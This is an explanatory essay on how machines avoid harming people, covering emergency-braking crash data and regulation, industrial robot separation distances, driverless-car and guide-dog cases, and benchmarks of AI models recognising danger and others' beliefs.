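A much larger study found a smaller benefit. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, used crash reports from 16 states. It compares the number of crashes a system is meant to prevent with the number of control crashes, which indicate how much the cars are exposed to traffic. For example, if cars without the system hit 100 pedestrians for every 1,000 control crashes and cars with it hit 90, the estimated reduction is 10%.

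PARTS estimated the actual reduction at 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. This estimate is based on about 17,000 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, so it deserves more weight than the earlier 27%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, though. Some cars without pedestrian braking in the PARTS study had ordinary emergency braking, and the researchers did not know whether drivers had left the systems switched on.

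Ordinary emergency braking did far better, reducing crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49.1%. The gap is just as wide among crashes with moderate or worse injuries (55.3% against 7.9%). This may be because people are harder to predict than cars, which mostly stay in their lanes, or because people are smaller and harder to detect. Crash records cannot separate the two explanations.

Tests on closed tracks suggest that a car's ability to protect pedestrians depends a good deal on detection, since a car cannot use information about a person's intentions until it has detected that person. In 2019 AAA drove cars at night towards a dummy crossing the road, and none of them avoided it. When AAA repeated the test at 40 km/h with four newer models, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, with large differences between models. AAA then dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that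 road workers wear. In daylight the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night it improved one car's response but caused another to fail to detect the dummy at all.

It is less clear how much darkness reduces the benefit of automatic pedestrian braking on real roads. PARTS found no condition that clearly changed its effect, although the study may have included too few crashes to detect a difference. *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking* (2026) estimates a larger benefit at night than by day.

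### Braking for nothing

A system that brakes more readily will catch more real dangers but also brake more often when there is no danger. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes complaints from lorry drivers whose brakes came on because of an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. In false braking, the system responds appropriately to a misleading signal, as ants did when they carried home healthy nestmates that smelled injured.

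NHTSA is reconsidering its rule on automatic emergency braking and is asking for evidence on false braking, among other matters. It issued the rule in May 2024 and required most manufacturers to comply by September 2029. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. The requirement does not apply below about 6 mph. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) points out that the rule will therefore not prevent most crashes in which a driver pulls forward slowly over somebody just in front of the bonnet.

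A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the proposal is still open for comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

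### Keeping a robot away from people

Industrial robots that share a floor with people often use an even cruder prediction. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops early enough that nobody can reach it while it is still moving. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets out the method, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, takes in most of its content. The robot must keep at least a distance S from any person:

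S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for an arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

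Unless the system measures the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 metres a second, straight towards the robot. For a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4, the distances might be:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robot's braking distance | 1 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.2 |
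| Reach into the monitored area | assumed | 0.2 |
| Position errors | assumed | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

A worst-case speed is a minimal dynamics model. It is the same for a worker coming to collect a part, going to lunch or standing with their back turned. It can leave out the worker's goal because it covers whatever a walking person might decide to do. It doesn't cover running, and protecting someone who ran at 3 metres a second would require another 0.7 metres of separation.

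The robot gets less work done when somebody stands a metre away to read a label, because it can't keep moving at full speed. It can continue at a quarter of that speed, since with the same braking force the required distance shrinks to about 0.66 metres.

ISO/TS 15066 also covers robots that may touch people. For these, it limits the force and pressure on different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons for a sustained press against the face and 140 for the fingers. The limits are based on what harms people rather than how they move, so the robot can apply them without predicting anyone's behaviour. Neither method rescues anyone, but both show that a machine that can move slowly needs to know little about people to avoid injuring them.

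### What prediction adds

A robot that can predict where a person will reach next can treat some directions as safer than others. Lasota and Shah (2015) tested the benefit in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*. People worked at a table with a robot arm that either took the shortest path to its target or planned its path around the space it predicted the person would use. When the robot planned around the person, people finished the task 5.57% faster and were 15.1% farther from the robot on average. The robot also spent 17.3% less time idle, and people reported feeling safer.

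Prediction improved both speed and separation, whereas the worst-case method trades one for the other. But the comparison robot ignored the person when planning its path, so plain avoidance might have produced some of the same benefit, as it might have in the corridor trials of the consequence engine. The study also measured distance and comfort, not injuries.

The danger of relying on prediction is that people do things the model leaves out. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let a robot judge, as it goes along, how far to trust its own model. The model assumes that people tend to choose actions that bring them closer to their goal:

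P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action for the goal)

The robot predicts that the person will take nearly the best route when β is high, and assigns equal probability to every available action when β is zero. Most methods fix β in advance, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as unknown and update it by Bayes' rule from the person's movements.

Suppose a robot is 90% confident in its model of a man crossing a hall. It gives a sidestep a 5% probability if the model is right and 33% if the model is useless. The man steps sideways to avoid a spill that the robot can't detect. The robot's confidence falls to 58%, and after a second sidestep to 17%. It now predicts that he could go almost anywhere, so it keeps well away from him. The robot has detected only that its model fits his movements badly, and still doesn't know about the spill or what he is trying to do. Detecting the bad fit gives some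 protection against acting on a wrongly inferred goal.

As the robot's confidence falls, its prediction spreads towards all the places the person could physically reach, which resembles the worst-case assumption in the factory. The two methods therefore work well together, because the robot can use the person's goal when it predicts well and fall back on simple physics when it doesn't. However, the robot needs time to notice that the goal is predicting poorly, and a person who behaves exactly as predicted until the last half-second gives no warning.

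### Driverless cars and pedestrians

Driverless cars use prediction on a far larger scale. Their software typically predicts several possible paths for each person nearby and gives each path a probability. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured.

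This is a far larger reduction than PARTS found for emergency braking, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of prediction. Waymo's cars also have more sensors than ordinary cars, monitor every direction at once and can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. The company has the data to test prediction separately in simulation, by replacing its learned predictions with straight-line ones and counting the collisions. Without such a test, the record supports the whole system and not any particular level of modelling. The comparison also comes from Waymo itself, though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

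A crash in January 2026 shows a limit of predicting an individual's path. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

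There was no path to predict until the child appeared. A driver could still have known that children run out near schools in the morning, and slowed down in advance. Slowing slightly would have been enough, since a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped with the same braking over the same distance. This knowledge is about a place and a time of day, not the movements or mind of any particular child, so a speed limit near schools can replace it.

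### Guide dogs

A guide dog protects the person who gives it orders. The handler normally knows the route and tells the dog when to go forward or turn, while the dog steers round obstacles and stops at kerbs. If the handler says "forward" as a car approaches, a trained dog refuses, which trainers call intelligent disobedience.

The dog also has to allow for a body unlike its own. It can walk under a low branch that would hit the handler in the face, or through a gap too narrow for the two of them. In the 1930s the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and his colleague Emanuel Sarris trained dogs to do this using a wheeled cart about as tall and wide as a person. The dog pulled the cart in harness and felt a jolt whenever the cart hit something the dog alone would have cleared. It learned to treat these things as obstacles.

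The method suggests that the dog may learn to move as if it were wider and taller, much as a driver gets used to the width of a van. It need not think of the handler as a person whose body can be hurt. The dog then has information about what would harm the handler, but it got this from its own collisions.

A guide dog that has learned never to step in front of a moving car, whatever command it hears, will refuse to leave the kerb at the right moment without representing its handler's mistake. The refusal looks more like theory of mind because the handler believes the road is clear, while the dog sees that it isn't and acts on what it sees. The third-box experiment with children has the same pattern.

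One experiment suggests that guide dogs do not understand that their handlers are blind. In *How do guide dogs of blind owners and pet dogs of sighted owners ask their owners for food?*, Gaunet (2008) put food out of the dogs' reach and watched how they behaved. Guide dogs looked at their owners, and back and forth between owner and food, about as much as pet dogs did. The only clear difference was that guide dogs licked their mouths noisily, which a blind person can hear, presumably because they had learned that the sound worked. The experiment isn't conclusive, because a dog might know more about its handler's sight while working than while begging, but it gives no support to the idea that safe guiding depends on understanding what the handler can see.

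### When a machine should refuse

Mirsky and Stone (2021) propose building a robotic guide dog in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*. They argue that an obedient robot is inadequate for people who need care, because it will carry out unsafe commands too. Like a guide dog, their robot would refuse an unsafe command or even insist on another course of action.

Robots had already refused orders in the laboratory. *"Sorry, I can't do that"* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid robot that a person tells to walk forward off a table. It declines because that would be unsafe. When the person promises to catch it, it walks. The robot was protecting itself, but a guide also needs to be able to reverse a refusal when it learns a new fact.

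*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the argument to artificial teammates in general and distinguishes levels of agency at which they might disobey. Other engineers have worked on guiding, the simpler half of the dog's job. In *Robotic Guide Dog*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2021) had a four-legged robot guide blindfolded people on a lead through narrow spaces. Its planner treated the robot and the person as a single system to avoid paths only the robot could follow, and let the lead go slack when a tight turn required it. The planner was explicitly designed to do what Uexküll's dogs learned to do from the cart.

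Knowing when to refuse is the harder part of a guide dog's job. Suppose a handler wrongly judges a road to be clear once in 100 crossings, and the dog refuses in 95% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 2% of the safe ones. In 10,000 crossings it will refuse correctly 95 times and needlessly 198 times, so about two refusals in three will be mistakes. The handler should still respect every refusal, because waiting takes a few seconds and crossing could be fatal. It would be much less acceptable for two in three of a car's automatic stops to be needless, since each one could cause a crash behind it.

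Standing still is nearly always safe, so a guide that can only refuse to cross needs to recognise the danger and little else. A guide that insists on a different route also has to know where the handler wants to go. If a guide refuses without explanation, the handler has to guess why. If it could say "car on your left", the handler could decide what to do.

### Dangers nobody planned for

Crash statistics cover the dangers that designers and researchers chose in advance. PARTS counted a pedestrian crash only if a single vehicle hit somebody with its front, because pedestrian braking is meant to prevent that kind of crash. If a car braked for a shadow and was hit from behind, that crash would not count against pedestrian braking in this analysis.

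Safety tests also influence the machines they measure. In 2019, IIHS began to require good results in a daylight pedestrian test for its safety awards. Three in five of the vehicles it tested then had the technology, and two years later nearly nine in ten new models did. Crash records revealed the weakness in the dark, which the daylight test could not have shown, and IIHS then developed a night test. More recently, AAA tested four 2026 models at junctions. According to Automotive Fleet, all four avoided collisions in the standard scenarios, but three failed when another vehicle turned.

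The clearest case of an unforeseen danger is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing, when a test car operated by Uber hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path again from scratch, so it did not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Like Winfield's dithering robots, it kept no memory of what it had just worked out. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The safety driver was not watching the road.

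The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system had a simpler model of people than Uber's software, and it would probably have saved her life.

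## Tests of large AI models as protectors of people

Uber's software was not designed to handle a pedestrian away from a crossing. Large AI models might handle dangers that nobody listed in advance better, because they learn from huge collections of text, images and video. Language models work with text, and vision-language models also take in images or video. "Model" here means the trained system itself, which may or may not represent the people around it.

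### Recognising what could injure someone

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on injury reports from American emergency departments (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). One part has 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old who has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The AI model predicts which of four injuries is most likely and how severe it would be. It is then given a possible action, such as telling the grandmother, and predicts how this would change the risk. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers.

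GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for how severe an injury would still be likely afterwards. These questions mostly test information about harm, the fifth level of modelling. An AI model that identifies the pill as poisonous is still a poor protector if it can't identify which response would help.

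A second part uses 287 videos of five to ten seconds, which the researchers made with a video generator. Of these, 94 show a realistic injury, and the rest show harmless scenes that might look dangerous. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower in the videos than in text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help create the benchmark. The video results matter more for protection than the text results because a robot has to recognise danger by sight.

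The AI models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human judges' answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of videos. These figures don't distinguish early answers from late ones. If the last chance to catch a falling child comes at 4.0 seconds, answers of 3.6 and 4.4 seconds both count as within half a second, but a robot that acts at 4.4 seconds is too late. Jindal and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were early or late, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose earlier moments than GPT-5.

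Half a second is also a finer distinction than the judges could reliably make, since the researchers accepted videos on which the judges' times had a standard deviation of up to a second. The question is about an injury that has already happened in the clip, so the AI model can answer with hindsight a rescuer doesn't have.

The third part tests whether an AI model respects the limits of a robot's body. For example, the instructions might say that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, and the model must look at a picture and point to objects the robot can safely lift. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More time to reason and extra training on just 200 examples each reduced the errors. A robot that makes such mistakes could correctly predict that a beam will fall on somebody but then try to catch it when it's too heavy for the robot to hold.

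### Choosing when to step in

A protector has to notice danger as it develops, without being asked. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a small robot called Reachy Mini. They compared four general AI models with their own system, ProAgent, in 60 cases. Twenty called for guidance during an activity, twenty called for a warning about an error or risk, and twenty required the robot to notice that someone needed attention. They told each system its general responsibilities and what the robot could do, but not what was going to happen.

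The timing error is the average gap between when the system responded and when it should have. The outcome score is the share of required events that the system brought about with the right content and for the right person or object:

outcome = events completed correctly / events required

A system scores zero if it breaks a required order. Announcing that the robot will do something doesn't count without evidence that it happened.

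| System | Guidance: error, outcome | Warning: error, outcome | Interaction: error, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 s, 0.748 | 2.35 s, 0.719 | 9.03 s, 0.618 |
| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |

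ProAgent did best in every category, but its lead was smallest in the warning cases, which are the closest to protection. Its outcome score there was 0.066 higher than Gemini 3's, or little more than one extra success in 20 cases. The group that built ProAgent also designed the test, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

The timing error penalizes early and late responses equally. Suppose the ideal moment to warn the man in the corridor is three seconds before he reaches the stairs, and he needs a second and a half to react and stop. A warning two seconds early might annoy him, but one two seconds late leaves him only one second, so he falls. A better measure of protection would count the warnings that came in time to prevent the harm and, separately, the needless ones.

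ProAgent uses two AI models. A small one decides up to five times a second whether to respond, and a larger one decides what to say or do. The researchers trained the small one on sequences from 20,258 videos, marked with the periods when a response would be useful. Neither model has a component for people's goals or beliefs, so any information ProAgent has about them is implicit.

To find out what this training contributed, Yang and colleagues kept the larger AI model and replaced the small one with its untrained version. They tested both systems on 200 recorded videos and scored them with F1, which reaches 100 only if the system responds in every period when help is wanted and at no other time. Training raised the score from 30.49 to 42.43 when the system knew what kind of help to look for. The delay before its first words hardly changed, so the system had improved at choosing when to respond.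 When given only a general role, such as assisting a driver, the trained version scored 33.45. Protection is more like this harder condition, because a protector doesn't know in advance which danger will come.

Systems with similar scores also differed greatly in how often they gave false alarms. In the harder condition, a rival system, LiveStar, scored 31.98, almost as much as ProAgent, but it spoke at the wrong time 7.65 times a minute, or about once every eight seconds. ProAgent did so about once every five and a half minutes. Some of LiveStar's responses may have been useful in ways the videos' labels didn't cover, but few people would keep listening to a protector that interrupted so often.

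Slow responses were a serious problem for the largest AI models. In the recorded videos, GPT-6, Gemini and Claude averaged between 14.55 and 19.81 seconds to produce their first words, partly because the researchers reached them over the internet. A man walking at 1.2 metres a second covers between 17 and 24 metres in that time. Gemini 3's small timing error in the warning cases suggests that the delay was shorter on the robot.

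The general AI models did better than ProAgent in another test, which did not limit computing time. A system had to respond within two seconds of the right point in a video. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 80.0% of 250 cases, GPT-6 in 73.2% and Claude Fable 5 in 71.6%, compared with 57.2% for ProAgent's timing model. ProAgent's advantage on the robot may therefore be due in large part to speed, and could disappear if the general AI models became faster. Most of ProAgent's mistakes in this test were early responses (71, compared with 10 late and 26 missing), which are usually the least harmful kind for a protector.

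A well-timed response also doesn't guarantee that the person is safer. In one recording, somebody sits down holding their lower leg, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recording doesn't show whether the person recovered or what help they wanted.

### Hazards that depend on the next action

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, distinguish situational risks from temporal ones. A situational risk depends on both the state of the room and the next action. For example, a fragile object on a worktop is in no danger until a robot is about to wipe the surface. The robot must deal with a temporal risk, such as a running tap, before it finishes the task, though not necessarily at once.

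Their system checks for situational risks after each action the robot takes. The robot names its next intended action, and a second AI model updates a record of nearby objects, including those now out of sight. The system then compares the record and the intended action with a set of safety rules. If a rule applies, the system advises the robot how to remove the hazard and continue, for example by moving the fragile object before wiping the worktop. Otherwise, the system doesn't interfere.

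Sima and colleagues tested the method on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks in which dangers arise along the way. It increased the rate of safe task completion by 30.3% for a robot controlled by Qwen3-VL-8B. This substantial gain came from considering what the robot itself was about to do. A robot can read its own next action from its plan, but it has to infer a person's.

The same kind of rule could protect the man in the corridor. An open staircase door is dangerous to him if he is about to lean on it. To apply the rule, the robot has to predict whether he will lean, which he would only do if he believed the door was shut. His beliefs could therefore matter to the prediction even though they aren't part of the rule.

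*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark of this kind, includes 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences of events. Cui and colleagues argue that earlier tests relied too much on rule-following and yes-or-no judgments, which show little about whether an AI model understands a hazard and can choose a safe action.

### When the intention is a poor guide

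AI models have become fairly good at naming what a person in a video is trying to do. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first proposes several possible intentions and then chooses the one that best fits the video. It reached up to 80% accuracy, about the same as people. But it assumes that the people it watches aren't deceiving anyone or pursuing goals they can't reach. This assumption fails for the man who means to rest against a door he thinks is shut, because the door is open. The test also covers only naming intentions, so it can't show whether a robot with this ability would protect anyone better.

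*ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different view of intentions, pointing out that a person's intentions may be "suboptimal", for instance when the person holds "negative beliefs". It concludes that a robot should rely more on its own understanding of the scene and of how the task works. If negative beliefs include mistaken ones, the corridor is an example. A robot that adopted the man's goal would help him reach the spot where he meant to lean, whereas one that reasoned from the scene would see an open staircase behind him.

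In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a person is tying up a full rubbish bag. A robot that predicts the next step and tries to do it will reach for the same bag and get in the way. If the robot can use the structure of the task, it can fetch a new bag in the meantime. They represent this structure as a graph showing which steps must wait for others and which can happen at the same time.

One benchmark has 5,383 videos of 75 tasks in assistance, maintenance and safety monitoring. At each moment, an AI model has to judge whether to intervene, identify the task and the current step, and predict what will happen next. The researchers' own system beat strong commercial AI models by 6.21% in judging whether to intervene, and it chose more actions that could be done at the same time as the person's.

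This supports using task structure to help with chores, but it provides little evidence about protection. The safety videos come from a collection of surveillance footage, and the benchmark uses them only to test whether an AI model can recognise that a scene calls for intervention. The robot doesn't have to choose an action, so the benchmark doesn't test whether reasoning from the scene leads to a better rescue. Many accidents also have no sequence of proper steps to put in a graph.

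A robot that reasoned only from the scene and ignored intentions would try to stop the electrician at the stairs, a surgeon with a scalpel and a firefighter entering a burning building. A robot can avoid some of these mistakes by using a person's intention to predict what they will do next, without treating it as an instruction to help them do it. It can use the man's intention to lean on the door to predict where he will be in a few seconds, and it can see the open staircase that makes that spot dangerous.

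### Naming a belief and using it

A robot that predicts people's actions from their beliefs must identify the beliefs and then work out what people will do because of them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these steps separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

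The best AI models answered the first question correctly more than 95% of the time, but they were usually much less accurate on the second. The current version of the study covers 21 models, including GPT-5, whose accuracy fell by at least 30%. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, predicted behaviour most accurately (84.1%). Most models were even less accurate on the third question.

Some AI models scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, because they consistently predicted that Mary would act on a fact that only the reader knew. A robot that made this mistake in the corridor could correctly report that the man hadn't noticed the open door, but still predict that he would walk round it, and so give no warning.

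But a protector could help Mary without predicting her behaviour. An AI model that has information about the mould could warn anyone who picks up the can, so a wrong answer to the second question would do no harm. Gu and colleagues didn't test what the AI models would do for Mary, so the results show a weakness in predicting behaviour that may or may not make the models worse at protecting people.

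Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined whether the gap between recognising what characters know and predicting their behaviour can be closed. In October 2026 they tested three small AI models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised what the characters knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder about the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Further training on a related example raised it to 69.7%.

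The AI model could make some use of the belief when the question included it, but often failed to do so by itself. Even with this reminder, it did only moderately better than guessing. Showing the model worked examples improved its predictions of behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0%, but worsened its judgments of whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

The gap remains in the small AI models and was still large in GPT-5. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3, so it is unknown whether the AI models in the Reachy Mini trials have the same weakness. Saxena and colleagues recommend publishing separate scores for recognising and using mental states. On its own, Llama's overall score of 51.5% would suggest a mediocre grasp of both.

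### Acting on what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) required AI models to act on what others know instead of answering questions about a story. The researchers placed several AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only certain rooms and could send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent might have to realise that a partner in another room couldn't see that a bowl had been moved, and use a message to tell that partner. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent what the others knew.

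There were 150 standard tasks and 150 hard ones. The researchers first tried each task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and dropped any task that the agents still failed. This makes it less likely that agents later failed because they couldn't find a room or handle an object. These are the average success rates for four of the seven AI models:

| AI model | Standard: task | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task | Hard: belief questions |
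|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which requires success in all three attempts at a task. All seven AI models scored zero on this measure on the hard tasks, while they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the 45.0% doesn't require three successes. An AI model that succeeds in 6.7% of independent attempts would succeed three times in a row on about one in 3,000 tasks. The researchers also generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current AI models had failed. But the average rates in the table can be compared directly, and they show a large gap on the hard tasks for every AI model.

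On the standard tasks, by contrast, both Gemini models succeeded more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. Of the four models, o3 was the best at answering those questions and the worst at completing the tasks. So on these tasks, how well a model reported its partner's knowledge was a poor guide to how well it worked with that partner. A model can correctly state what its partner believes but fail to use that information, and it can also act appropriately without being able to state what the partner believes.

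The researchers traced 93% of a sample of failures to problems in sharing and using information. Agents withheld facts that a partner needed, forgot which rooms the partner could enter, or used their few messages on the wrong things. A robot that saw the open door and never mentioned it would be making the first mistake. But nobody in *EnactToM* is in danger, and the partners are AI agents waiting for information. None of these studies measures both how well an AI model understands people's beliefs and how often it saves those people from harm, so it is still unknown whether a better grasp of beliefs would make these models better protectors.

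### Which ablation would show that a belief matters

A robot might warn the man in the corridor and, when asked, correctly explain that he thought the door was shut. But it may have warned him only because he was close to an open staircase, and worked out his belief after being asked. The false-belief helping task leaves a similar doubt about toddlers, who could have fetched the toy without considering what the adult believed.

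Direct questions also show that beliefs are relevant. Wagner and colleagues asked AI models how many layers of belief ("she thinks that he thinks") each question in two well-known tests required. GPT-4o was almost always right, which suggests that the tests barely measure whether an AI model can tell when it needs to think about beliefs. In an emergency, a protector has to recognise that need without a question to prompt it.

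An experimenter could start with pairs of videos that are identical except that the man sees the open door in one of them. A robot that warns him in both isn't using his belief. If it warns him only when he hasn't seen the door, it might still be responding to a turn of his head. The experimenter would also need videos in which he finds out another way, such as from a colleague, and videos in which he looks at the door before somebody opens it. A robot that used his belief should stay silent whenever he knows the door is open, however he learned it, and should warn him if he looked only before it was opened.

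The more decisive ablation would change the robot's internal activity rather than the video, as one could do with the agents that covered landmarks. While the robot watched the same man, the experimenter would remove the activity for "he thinks the door is shut" or replace it with the activity for "he knows it is open". If the robot had been warning him because of his belief, switching it to "he knows" should stop the warning. Its estimates of his path and of whether the door was open should stay the same. If the robot's answer about his belief changed but it still warned him, the activity for his belief affected only its answers, not its warnings. The control would be a random change of the same size, since any damage to the system might disrupt its warnings.

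The results would also depend on how the robot acted without the missing information. Suppose 100 people approach the door and 30 of them haven't noticed that it is open. A robot that knows who they are can warn just those 30. If it loses this information and warns everybody, 70 people hear a needless warning, but nobody is in more danger. If it instead assumes that everyone has noticed the open door, it warns no one, and all 30 may fall.
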